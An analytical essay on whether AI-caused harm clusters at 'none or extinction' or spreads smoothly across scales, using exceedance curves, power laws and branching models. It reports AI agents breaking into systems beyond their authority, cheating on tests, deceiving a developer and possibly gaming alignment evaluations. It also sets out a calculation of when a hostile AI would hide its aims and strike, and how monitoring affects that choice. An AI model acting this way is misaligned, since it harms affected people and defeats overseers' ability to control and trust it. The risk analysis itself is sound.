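# How the harm caused by AI might be distributed by size: all or nothing, or spread across every scale

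## What does it mean to ask how AI harm is distributed by size?

People who expect serious harm from AI disagree about how large that harm is likely to be. Some expect it to kill either almost no one or almost everyone and think anything in between is unlikely, while others expect harm at every scale, with disasters that kill thousands far more likely than those that kill billions.

Much of the argument has taken place on forums and on prediction markets, websites where people bet on future events. *scrooge mcduck's shortform*, a set of notes on the forum LessWrong, says that plagues, wars and financial disasters all follow a "power law curve" and that the right starting assumption for AI is a curve of the same family. The notes also describe a rival curve, "almost approaching being binary", in which a few people die in self-driving cars, others lose money to hackers, and a few years later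 more than eight billion people die in the same second. scrooge mcduck doubts that anyone knows enough to move so far from the starting assumption. In the comments on Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, a user asked Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who thinks AI is highly likely to cause human extinction, which parameter could make AI go suddenly from killing no one to killing everyone. Lovre's *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction* describes the same two-peaked shape, but for the value of the whole future rather than for deaths, and rejects it.

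### One event, a running total, or a range of opinions

Severity is the size of a harm, measured in deaths or money, which are both stand-ins for the harm itself. Rougier (2016), in *Notes on Risk Assessment, I*, defines loss as a measurable surrogate for harm because very little of what matters to people can be measured. Whichever unit is used, a question about severity can concern a single event or everything that happens by some date.

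Forecasting questions differ in whether they add up deaths from separate events. Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* requires all the deaths to come from one source. One glitch that kills people over several months counts as one disaster, but deaths from two unrelated disasters are not added together. Another Manifold question does add deaths up. When a user asked whether a fleet of self-driving cars, safer than human drivers but occasionally lethal, would count once it had killed more than a thousand people, the reply was yes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) put both kinds of question to one panel. The first was about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the second was about a global catastrophe, defined as the loss of over a tenth of the world's population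 within five years.

In Rougier's notation, if N events happen in a period, with losses L₁, L₂ and so on, the total loss is T = L₁ + L₂ + … + L_N. A thousand crashes with one death each give T = 1,000, though no single loss exceeds 1. But when a second event in the period is improbable (Rougier sets the limit at 1 in 20), the chance that T exceeds some amount is roughly the chance of any event multiplied by the chance that a single event's loss exceeds that amount. The curves for total loss and single-event loss therefore have nearly the same shape for rare and enormous disasters, but they differ for small, frequent events.

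The third quantity is the spread of people's estimates of the chance of doom, often written p(doom). The same words describe this spread, but it has nothing to do with the size of harm. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports estimates of 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy and about 20% from Elon Musk, while Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some of these people took doom to mean extinction, and others took it to mean the collapse of civilisation or loss of control over society. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) tries to explain a similar gap, between 99% and effectively zero. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) uses for comparison a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for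 extinction or a similarly severe disempowerment of humanity. A mean three times the median suggests that a minority gave very high estimates, but it doesn't show how many deaths a lesser disaster would cause.

The distribution of harm by size is easily confused with the distribution of estimates of how likely a catastrophe is. *Dissolving AI Risk* puts a probability of 33.2% on a world where the risk of a loss-of-control catastrophe is below 1%, and 7.6% on a world where it exceeds 35%. This distribution covers the chances of one outcome, not the number of deaths. If every expert agreed on a 20% chance of extinction and an 80% chance of no harm, their opinions would have a single peak, but the distribution of severity would have two. Experts could also split into two camps over the chance of extinction while all expecting the probability of harm to fall smoothly as its size increases. When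 doom means extinction, a p(doom) figure gives only the probability of the largest harm, while the dispute about shape concerns the probabilities of all the smaller ones.

### The exceedance curve and its possible shapes

That curve is the exceedance curve. For each severity x it gives the probability that harm X reaches at least x:

S(x) = P(X ≥ x)

Safety engineers use an FN curve to show the chance per year of an accident killing at least a given number of people. TU Delft's *Risk Curve* builds one from two possible accidents, one killing 10 people with a probability of 1 in 100 per year and the other killing 100 with a probability of 1 in 1,000 per year. The chance of at least 10 deaths is the sum of the two, 0.011, and the chance of at least 100 is 0.001. The area under the curve equals the expected number of deaths, 0.2 per year.

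An exceedance curve can fall or stay level as x grows, but it can't rise, because every disaster that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000. Betting odds can still break this rule. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a comparison of forecasts by severity, reports that scrooge mcduck's markets at one point gave a 56% chance of an AI disaster with at least 10,000 deaths and a 55% chance of one with at least 1,000. Each market had fewer than 15 traders.

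A power law is an exceedance curve in which multiplying the severity by a fixed factor always divides the probability by the same factor. Above some minimum m,

S(x) = S(m) × (m/x)ᵃ

where a is the tail index. With a = 1, a tenfold rise in severity makes the probability ten times smaller, whether the step goes from a hundred deaths to a thousand or from a million to ten million. With a = 2 it becomes a hundred times smaller. A smaller index therefore means likelier extremes. On paper with logarithmic scales on both axes the curve is a straight line of slope −a. One trap awaits anyone who compares published figures. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, writes the law for the density, the probability per unit of severity, and the density's exponent is always larger by one. Newman's statement that most power laws in nature have exponents between 2 and 3 corresponds to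 a tail index between 1 and 2.

Power laws belong to the wider class of heavy-tailed distributions, whose exceedance curves fall more slowly than any exponential, meaning that S(x) × eᵗˣ grows without limit for every positive t. The lognormal distribution, a bell curve in the logarithm of x, is heavy-tailed but is not a power law. Under nearly all heavy-tailed models in practical use, a huge total loss almost always comes from one huge event rather than from many moderate ones. This is a further reason why the curves for events and for totals agree at very large losses. Strictly, no distribution of deaths can be heavy-tailed, because the number of people is finite and the curve must reach zero, so for deaths the term describes how the curve falls before it nears that limit.

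The density f of a bimodal distribution has peaks at two severities, x₁ and x₂, and is lower than both peaks at some severity x₀ between them. In the AI debate, the peaks lie near no harm and near extinction. The exceedance curve of such a distribution drops early, stays almost level across the middle range, and drops again at the end.

### Three curves that agree at a hundred deaths

Three made-up forecasts each give a 50% chance of at least 100 deaths. In the first, which is thin-tailed, every additional 100 deaths halves the probability, so the chance of at least x deaths is S(x) = 2 to the power −x/100. The second follows a power law above 100 deaths with a tail index of 0.5, which is well below Newman's usual range and so makes extreme death tolls more likely than an index within that range would. The third gives a 10% chance that all 8 billion people die and a 90% chance of a thin-tailed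 outcome, adjusted so that the total chance of at least 100 deaths is again 50%.

| | Thin-tailed | Power law, a = 0.5 | Two peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 100 deaths | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| At least 1,000 | 0.1% | 16% | 10.03% |
| At least 1 million | 1 in 10³⁰¹⁰ | 0.5% | 10% |
| At least 1 billion | smaller still | 0.016% | 10% |
| All 8 billion | smaller still | 0.0056% | 10% |
| Expected deaths | 144 | about 890,000 | about 800 million |

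In the last two columns, the power law is the more pessimistic forecast up to 2,500 deaths, and the two-peaked forecast is more pessimistic beyond that. Rougier warns that whole curves, unlike single numbers, can't always be ranked from best to worst. The chance of a disaster that kills at least a thousand people but fewer than a billion is about 16% under the power law and 0.03% under the two-peaked forecast, a ratio of nearly six hundred.

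They differ even more in the escalation probability, the chance that a disaster that has reached one severity goes on to reach a higher one. Once a disaster has killed a thousand people, the chance that it goes on to cause extinction is 1 in 2,800 under the power law and 99.7% under the two-peaked forecast. Someone who believed the two-peaked forecast would see a single AI event that killed several thousand people as a sign that almost everyone was about to die, while someone who believed the power law would see it as a bad disaster of a familiar kind.

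A smooth distribution can still be dangerous. AI Safety Book's *Tail Events and Black Swans* warns that rare extreme events can dominate the expected impact in long-tailed domains. In the middle column, for example, outcomes of a billion deaths or more have a probability of 0.016% but account for over four-fifths of the expected deaths.

The power-law column also depends on how the table handles the maximum number of deaths. The formula assigns some probability to 16 billion deaths, which is impossible, so the table counts everything beyond 8 billion as extinction. With a tail index of 0.5, this puts only 0.0056% on extinction. A power law that gave a 50% chance of at least a hundred deaths and a 10% chance of at least 8 billion would need an index of about 0.09. The table would then put a full 10% on extinction, creating a second peak even though the underlying curve is smooth. Anyone who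 combines a power law with a high probability of extinction therefore ends up close to the two-peaked camp on extinction, but still expects many more mid-sized disasters.

### Peaks that come from the axis or the bins

The density of a power law is highest at its minimum and falls from there on. It has no other peak. A histogram can supply one all the same. Sort the power-law forecast above into bins a hundred deaths wide, with an open-ended bin at the top:

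| Deaths | Probability |
|---|---|
| Under 100 | 50% |
| 100–199 | 14.6% |
| 200–299 | 6.5% |
| 300–399 | 3.9% |
| 400 or more | 25% |

The second of these two apparent peaks is a single bin that contains everything from 400 deaths to the end of humanity. Open-ended top bins are common; the one in MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*, for example, starts at a million deaths. Newman corrects for unequal bins by dividing each count by the width of its bin, but this doesn't work for a bin with no upper edge. The exceedance curve needs no bins, which is partly why Newman prefers it.

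The same point came up in a dispute over a poll. *Various AI doom pathways (and how likely they are)*, a LessWrong post, cited a poll of people's probabilities of AI-caused extinction, described the answers as strongly bimodal and inferred that the two groups must be using fundamentally different methods. A commenter replied that the poll did not show this. The commenter argued that the natural scale for a probability p is the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), which runs from minus infinity at 0% to plus infinity at 100%. On that scale, the two outer answers covered unbounded ranges and the two middle answers bounded ones, so a broad distribution with a single peak would put much of its weight in the outer answers. The commenter judged the results consistent with one bell curve in log-odds, with a mean around −2.5 (a probability of about 8%) and a standard deviation around 5.

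Dividing that bell curve into ten bins of ten percentage points each puts 52% of respondents in the lowest bin, 17% in the highest and between 3% and 6% in each of the others, so one broad group of people looks like two factions. The commenter's case does depend on the choice of log-odds, because the same distribution has two peaks on an ordinary percentage axis. But two peaks don't imply two methods of thinking. Kestin and Soares used seven unequal bins for the audience of a talk at Harvard, and cautioned that a move of one bin could mean 5 percentage points at the ends of the scale and 20 in the middle.

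Changing the axis moves peaks because density is probability per unit of the axis, and the units change. If x has density f(x), a new variable u has density g(u) = f(x) × |dx/du|. *A PDF PSA, or Never gonna set_xscale again* (2020) explains this rule for astronomers, using the example of a distribution that is flat per unit of log x and falls steadily per unit of x. The shift can be large for a lognormal, whose density per unit of x peaks at exp(μ − σ²), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of ln x. With a median of 1,000 deaths and σ = 3, that peak is at about an eighth of one death. The same forecast peaks at 1,000 deaths when plotted against the logarithm of deaths.

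Changing the scale of an axis can create a peak as well as move one. *In search of noise-induced bimodality*, a paper on measurements of living cells, shows data with one peak on a linear scale and two on a logarithmic scale, because the logarithm squeezes many large values into a short stretch of axis. The choice of scale does not explain every case of two peaks. The paper also checked an earlier experiment on cell signalling and confirmed two peaks at all but one of the doses examined.

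Medians and other quantiles do not move in this way. *Stochastic Processes with Modified Lognormal Distribution Featuring Flexible Upper Tail* (2025) states that any transformation that preserves order leaves them where they were. The chance of at least a million deaths is also the same whatever scale the axis uses. So the safest way to test an all-or-nothing forecast is to check how much probability lies between two stated severities, such as a thousand deaths and a billion. If that probability is close to zero, with substantial probability on both sides, the forecast has a gap that does not depend on how the graph is drawn.

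### Two smooth models in one forecast

The two-peaked forecast in the example is a mixture, a weighted average of two distributions:

f(x) = w × f₁(x) + (1 − w) × f₂(x)

The exceedance curves average in the same way. The mixture can have two peaks even if each component has only one. Near the centre of the first model f₁ is large, near the centre of the second f₂ is large, and both are small in the middle if the centres are far enough apart. Two bell curves with equal weights and equal spread give two peaks when their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. For example, on a logarithmic axis, bell curves centred at 100 deaths and a billion deaths are seven factors of ten apart. The mixture has two clear peaks if each curve has a standard deviation of one factor of ten, but a single broad hump if each has a standard deviation of four factors of ten.

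The two components might be two processes in the world, such as ordinary accidents and an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the future against human wishes. They might also be two theories that one person is undecided between. If a forecaster gives 99% to the power law in the example and 1% to the two-peaked forecast, their overall chance of extinction is about 0.11%. That is nineteen times the figure under the power law alone, and roughly 95% of it comes from the two-peaked forecast. The chance of at least a million deaths rises only from 0.5% to 0.6%, but the escalation probability from a million deaths to extinction rises from about 1% to 18%.

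## Why might a hostile AI cause either no disaster or a total one?

A forecast with one peak near no harm and another near extinction needs a process that skips the sizes in between. The usual candidate is AI takeover by a hostile system, meaning one whose goals conflict with people's and that would act on them if it could. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, analyse an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Those premises concern whether people survive, and they leave open how many smaller disasters come first. A gap in the middle of the distribution needs a longer argument:

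1. Harm on the largest scale requires overcoming human resistance.
2. An attempt to overcome it either succeeds almost completely or fails almost completely.
3. A capable AI that knows its own odds waits until it can win.
4. Once it has won, nothing limits the damage.

If all four premises are true, hostile AI does almost no harm until some system is strong enough to win, and then that system kills everyone. Critics dispute each premise, but most of the disagreement is about whether a hostile AI would wait until it could win.

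### Resistance and what lies beyond it

Most disasters stop growing partly because people act against them. They switch off the machine, close the border or evacuate the town. A disaster that kills everyone has to outrun those efforts or defeat them, and an opponent that plans can try to defeat them on purpose. (Whether the record of past wars and plagues can tell us anything about such an opponent is a separate dispute.)

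Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who together wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025) that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to being hominids did not travel a tenth of the distance to the moon. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that damage rises in proportion to intelligence, but a weaker reason to rule out partial disasters. Rockets reached the edge of space in the 1940s and orbit in 1957, twelve years before anyone walked on the moon, so once people could build rockets, they covered the intermediate distances one after another. The chance of a partial disaster from AI depends on how long systems remain strong enough to do great damage but too weak to defeat humanity.

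Yudkowsky and Soares think that humanity has essentially lost once a rogue superintelligence exists, and that it won't cause a smaller disaster first that could serve as a warning. But they allow for large disasters from weaker systems, such as a terrorist using AI to make a bioweapon that "decimates the population". Taken literally, that means killing one in ten people, or about 800 million, which is far from both no disaster and a total one. Their view is therefore all-or-nothing about superintelligence, and doesn't require the whole distribution of AI harm to have two peaks.

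Success may also come in degrees. titotal (2024) points out in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* that few people want to rule the world, but many would like to rule one country or seize a billion-dollar company. Those aims are far easier, so people with AI help should achieve them earlier and more often. The same could be true of an AI with modest goals. Cappelen and colleagues describe another route to extinction that needs no superintelligence. In their scenario, millions of AIs of roughly human ability run weapons and large parts of the economy, and come into conflict with people. A fight between sides of similar strength could kill almost any number of people.

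The claim that nothing limits the damage after an AI wins depends on the AI's motives as well as its power. Cappelen and colleagues see two sources of conflict, scarce resources and people's plans to control AI systems. An AI that had won would have removed the people who could stop it, but it would still need a reason to kill the rest. If some takeovers would leave most people alive, the distribution's peak at extinction would be lower, even if the AI had complete control of the world.

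### Why a capable system might wait

When a ship's crew intends to mutiny, sensible sailors keep quiet until enough of the others are on their side, so the captain may see no failed mutiny before the successful one. This can happen without any sudden change in the crew, because discontent can build up week by week without the captain noticing.

One argument distinguishes an AI's ability to take over the world from its abilities to deceive people and to judge whether a takeover would work. If all three improve gradually, but deception and judgement become good earlier than takeover, a hostile system would know that it was too weak, hide its intentions, and attack only when it was likely to succeed. Its first attempt would then probably succeed, so a disaster could come without warning even if no ability had improved suddenly, contrary to what people often assume.

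A small calculation shows what waiting depends on. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at G, a failed attempt at −L, and quiet retirement by its developers at 0. If its chance of winning today is p, an attack is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. Call the value of waiting W. The AI attacks when

p ≥ (W + L) / (G + L)

Suppose G and L are both 100, and the AI expects a 95% chance of winning if it attacks in a year. That attack would be worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 90. If there is a 1 in 9 chance that its developers retire it first, W is 8/9 of 90, or 80. The AI should then attack today only if its chance of winning is at least 90%.

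If every hostile AI faced those numbers and knew its odds exactly, at least nine attacks in ten would succeed. Failed attempts would be at most a ninth as common as total disasters, which is close to the two-peaked forecast.

The threshold falls quickly when time is short. If the chance of retirement rises to 2 in 3, W drops to 30 and the AI attacks at a 65% chance of success. If a failed attempt also leaves it no worse off than retirement (L = 0), it attacks at about 32%. An AI that is certain to be retired and has nothing to lose by failing attacks at any odds. titotal makes the same point with an AI that accepts a one-in-a-million chance because it values victory so highly. titotal also lists events that could cut the wait short: people might discover the plan or shut the system down, the public might demand a ban, or a stronger AI with different goals might arrive and destroy it.

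Better monitoring changes both the overall risk from a hostile AI and how the harm is likely to be distributed by size. An AI that expects its developers to catch it soon has reason to try early, when it will probably fail. If monitoring is weak and the AI expects nobody to notice it, it has reason to wait until its odds are good, which makes a split between no disaster and a total one more likely.

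### Overconfidence and the first attack

An AI acts on its estimate of its chance of success, and that estimate may be badly wrong. titotal's "Leeroy Jenkins principle" says that when many systems are plotting independently, the first attack comes from whichever has most overestimated its chances. The name comes from a video-game player who charges in while his team is still planning and gets everyone killed. Even if most of the systems judge their odds well, they may have no influence on when the first attack happens.

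The decision model above can show how much this matters. Suppose there are four successive generations of AI, each with twenty hostile systems. A system's true chance of winning is 1% in the first generation, 10% in the second, 50% in the third and 90% in the fourth. Each system attacks if it believes its chance is at least 90%. Its belief, in log-odds, equals the true value plus a random error from a bell curve centred on zero. The table gives the chance that the first attack fails, if any system attacks.

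| Standard deviation of the errors | Twenty systems with separate errors | Twenty copies with one shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 20% | 11% |
| 2 | 58% | 21% |
| 3 | 85% | 33% |

A standard deviation of 2 means that about one in six systems with an even chance of winning would estimate that chance at 88% or more. That seems a modest error for a question as hard as whether a system can defeat humanity, but it is enough to make failure more likely than success when the systems err independently.

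The right-hand column shows why similarity between AI systems matters. Twenty copies of one model may all make the same mistake, so that none is more overconfident than the rest. When errors are shared, the first attack comes later and succeeds more often. A world with a few widely copied models is therefore closer to the all-or-nothing forecast than a world with many unrelated ones.

titotal's own simulations concern timing. In one, a thousand hostile AIs each guess how many years of preparation they need for an 80% chance of victory. The right answer is 10 years, and the guesses have a standard deviation of 2. The first attack most often comes after about 3.8 years. With ten AIs it comes at about 7.5 years, and almost always too early. Only with three does titotal find a decent chance that the first attacker has prepared for long enough. That chance can be worked out directly: each guess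 is as likely to be too high as too low, so none of the three attacks early in one case out of eight. For ten AIs the figure is 1 in 1,024.

In another version, developers release the AIs over five years, while the preparation time they need falls from 10 years to 1 and their errors shrink from 3 years to 1. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack came 1.7 years in, and the median attacker was 7.6 years short of the preparation it needed. titotal warns against treating the numbers as serious predictions, but they show how easily one early and foolish system can spoil the plans of better ones.

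The AI also wins in some versions of titotal's model. In one, the releases were spread over 50 years, while the preparation time fell from 100 years to 1 and the errors fell from 10 years to a tenth of a year. Even the overconfident early systems planned for so long that accurate later ones overtook them. When the preparation time started at 70 years instead of 100, the first attack was premature again. So the reply works if early systems think a takeover is within reach, and fails if abilities improve so fast that strong systems arrive before the weak ones attack.

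titotal accepts that an extremely rapid jump in ability would defeat the argument, and considers one very unlikely. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the OpenAI incident described below, is less sure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a horizon of months, because AI that improves AI might suddenly produce systems able to topple states or overpower humanity. The case for early failed attacks is weakest in that scenario, since a rapid enough jump leaves no period in which a weaker system has time to attack.

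An attack that comes too early counts as an intermediate catastrophe only if it does serious damage. If engineers notice the plot and switch the system off, nobody dies and the failure adds to the peak near no harm. In titotal's sketch of a future history, one round of failed attacks kills dozens of people, and a botched attempt at a supervirus kills several thousand. Failures like these would fill the range from ten to ten thousand deaths but leave the range from a million to a billion nearly as empty as before.

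Harms in the upper part of the range would have to come from AIs that were almost strong enough to defeat humanity. In the table's row for a standard deviation of 2, about three-fifths of the failures among systems with separate errors come from the generation with an even chance of winning. A system that nearly defeats humanity could plausibly kill millions. The expected number of such attacks depends on how long AI stays at that level and how people react to earlier, weaker attacks.

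AI could also cause mid-sized disasters without being hostile. titotal imagines a well-meaning logistics system that misreads a label and sends smallpox to the wrong laboratory, and notes that even a programmable calculator could kill billions if someone connected it to nuclear launch systems. An AI that makes this sort of mistake isn't hiding its intentions or waiting for a better moment to act, so the takeover argument doesn't cover such accidents, even if that argument is entirely sound.

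### Have real systems waited?

Several incidents in 2026 are evidence about whether AI systems misbehave openly while they are still too weak to succeed. In the largest, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. Two staff members of the evaluation organisation METR and a contractor from Redwood Research investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. According to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), around 1,200 agents used the board to try to cheat on a test, and around 700 joined the attack to get the answers.

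Anthropic's models misbehaved in tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 had internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it tried to deceive a real software developer (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to someone else's systems after the testers had incorrectly told it that it was in a simulation with no internet connection.

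None of these systems waited to misbehave until it could get away with it, which gives some support to titotal, who expected clumsy misbehaviour to come first. How much support depends on what the agents were trying to do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic had earlier been less critical of the models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin that Anthropic had told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration".

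An agent with a narrow task has little reason to wait. The answers to today's test will be worthless next year, so W is close to zero in the decision model, and acting now is worthwhile even if success is unlikely. An AI that wanted control of the world would have more reason to wait, because control would still be valuable later. The incidents show that current models will break rules and deceive people when a task rewards it, but they are much weaker evidence about when a system with long-range goals would attack.

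The line between narrow and long-range goals may be less clear than this suggests. A year after their book appeared, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's forum name) and Sabien (2026) wrote in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the summer's groups of agents had also set out to acquire resources and internet access, chosen leaders and investigated their own mortality. These agents had been assigned small tasks, yet they sought resources and internet access, which are useful for almost any larger aim.

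Companies were slow to notice. Jackson and Ford report that OpenAI missed several chances to spot the activity, the earliest in late May. Anthropic found three of its four incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, which dated from January and was found only in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and found no other case as serious. Such a scan can find a break-in, but it would not detect a model that was behaving well as a temporary strategy.

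Good behaviour in tests has the same weakness. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the UK institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved, or the newer models may have detected that they were being tested. Cotra finds it hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the companies' alignment tests, and says there is no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to seize control. If a harmless system and a patient hostile one would both pass the tests, a pass should hardly change anyone's estimate of which kind they have.

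Models' abilities are easier to test than their intentions. From mid-February to mid-March 2026, METR assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). According to 80,000 Hours' summary, *Landmark new METR report* (2026), models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments" in pursuit of their own goals, such as getting more computing power. But they were too bad at key parts of the process to do meaningful damage yet. An AI that knew its limits and wanted more than a brief escape would have had good reason to wait.

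Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected. The company rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in its previous rating, as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes.

In October, METR reviewed that part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards and on alignment training, which developers use to give models acceptable goals. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were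 not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

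The takeover argument predicts that limited ability will keep risk low in the years before the threshold. We would see the same thing if no model ever came to want control, so the review can't decide between the two. It does mean that the main protection in July 2026 was the models' limited ability, which will protect us less as models improve. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its analysis that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. If they did, AI's odds of taking over could go from hopeless to good between one model and the next, with no generation in between to try at even odds and fail.

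## Which processes produce a gap between small and huge harms, and which produce a smooth tail?

A hostile AI that waits until it can win would leave a gap between small and huge harms. An accident that spreads can leave the same gap without anyone intending it, but a slightly different accident can produce a smooth tail instead. In the simplest model of spreading, whether the result is a gap or a smooth tail depends on one number.

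### Failures that trigger further failures

That model is the branching process, in which one failure triggers a random number of further failures, R on average. Each of those triggers more, with the same average, until a generation triggers none. *Criticality and self-organization in branching processes* (Corral and Font-Clos, 2012) traces the idea to Francis Galton, who asked whether chance alone could explain why prominent surnames disappeared. Scientists at Los Alamos later used the same mathematics to model neutrons in a chain reaction.

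If the number of failures that each one triggers follows a Poisson distribution (the standard one for counts of independent events), the chance that an outbreak ends after exactly n failures is

P(n) = (Rn)ⁿ⁻¹ × e⁻ᴿⁿ / n!

This formula gives very different exceedance curves for three values of R:

| Total failures | R = 0.5 | R = 1 | R = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 | 1.4% | 26% | 80% |
| At least 100 | 1 in 57 billion | 8% | 80% |
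| At least 10,000 | practically zero | 0.8% | 80% |
| At least 1 million | practically zero | 0.08% | 80% |

With R = 0.5, the average outbreak has two failures, and 61% of outbreaks stop at the first. With R = 1, the chance of at least n failures is close to 0.8/√n, a power law with a tail index of 1/2, so multiplying n by 100 divides the chance by about ten.

An outbreak dies out only if every chain started by the first failure dies out. When R = 2, the probability q of dying out therefore satisfies q = e^(−2(1 − q)), which gives a q of about 20%. The outbreaks that die out do so after 1.7 failures on average. The other 80% grow without limit in this model, but in a real population they run out of targets. In the simplest epidemic model, they stop after reaching about 80% of the population. Among a billion computers, such an outbreak would hit either a handful or about 800 million. The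 chance that it would reach a hundred computers and then die out is less than one in a quadrillion.

So the branching process can give either shape, but the power law needs R to be almost exactly 1. For R slightly below 1, *Topological properties of epidemic aftershock processes* (2019) approximates P(n) as proportional to n^(−3/2) × e^(−n(1 − R)²/2). The power law therefore holds only up to about 2/(1 − R)² failures, which is 200 for R = 0.9 and 20,000 for R = 0.99. For it to hold up to a billion failures, R would have to be within 0.00005 of 1. When R is slightly above 1, there is a gap between small and huge outbreaks. With R = 1.1, about 82% of outbreaks die out, nearly all of them before a thousand failures, and the rest reach about 18% of the population.

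Earthquakes do follow a power law, with a tail index of about 0.67 for the energy released, so something must keep them near the critical point. Corral and Font-Clos describe models of "self-organized" criticality, in which feedback pulls the system back towards R = 1. Companies could create similar feedback by connecting more and more AI agents while incidents stay small, and cutting connections after a large one. But the feedback would have to be very precise to produce a power law across many orders of magnitude.

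Smooth tails can also arise without fine tuning. Suppose R varies between incidents and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Averaging the formula over those values gives a chance of about 1/(2n) of at least n failures, which is a power law with a tail index of 1. The large outbreaks come from the few incidents with R close to 1. If some incidents have R well above 1, they add a second peak.

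Human intervention can smooth the curve as well. If an outbreak keeps doubling in size, and people have a probability s of stopping it before each doubling, the chance that it completes k doublings is (1 − s)ᵏ. Each doubling in size reduces the probability by the same factor, so the distribution is a power law, with a tail index of −log₂(1 − s). The index is 1 when s is 50%. When s is 10%, the index is 0.15 and the curve is nearly flat. Explosive growth can therefore produce a smooth tail if people have a fair chance of stopping it at every size, but it leaves a gap if they can stop it only at the start.

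The obvious counterpart in AI is software that copies itself. Defenders may have little time to respond, as ordinary computer worms have shown. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) recounts that the Code Red worm reached hundreds of thousands of machines in less than a day, and that Slammer infected most vulnerable machines in about ten minutes. For AI agents that pass harmful instructions to one another, R is the number of agents each one contacts, multiplied by the chance that a contacted agent takes them up.

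Laboratory experiments have produced an R above 1. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) ran a self-copying AI program 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines. On average it copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 61.8%, over about five generations. A constant R of about 1.5 would give roughly that total. But the researchers had planted common vulnerabilities on the machines, so the result is weak evidence of how the program would spread on a well-maintained network. In simulated populations of AI assistants, *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found that R was 1.3 to 2.1 early in an outbreak and fell below 1 once few uninfected assistants were left.

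*AgentWorm* (2026) projected a much higher R, of 21 to 32, for networks of agents by assuming that operators clean up only 5% of infections in each round of contact. R depends directly on how fast people remove infections, so such a projection can be wrong by a large factor even if the experiments behind it are sound.

Bad behaviour might spread between agents even when nobody has attacked them. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* as an explanation for episodes like the break-in at Hugging Face, where hundreds of agents joined an attack. They tested models on 20 tasks, and on normal versions the models took prohibited actions in 0–5% of cases. When the researchers inserted a record of harmful work already in progress and told the model to continue, the rate rose to 40–95%. If real agents took up harmful plans at those higher rates,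 each would have to pass its plan to only 1.1 to 2.5 others for R to exceed 1.

The experiment tested a single handover with artificial records, not a chain of them. Wu and colleagues say that R has to be estimated separately for each deployment, using data on how often agents contact one another and how quickly they recover. Their result still shows why a low rate of misbehaviour in isolated tests is weak evidence about R. Those tests measure how often outbreaks start, but the shape of the distribution depends on how outbreaks spread after that.

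### Cascades that speed up as they grow

In a branching process, each failure triggers others independently. Many systems instead fail only when enough of the things connected to them have failed. A bank may survive the collapse of one borrower but not of four, and a person may ignore a rumour until several friends repeat it.

Duncan Watts, a sociologist, built a model of this in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002). Each node in a random network has z neighbours on average. A node switches on permanently when at least a fraction φ of its neighbours are on. Watts switches on one node and counts how many follow.

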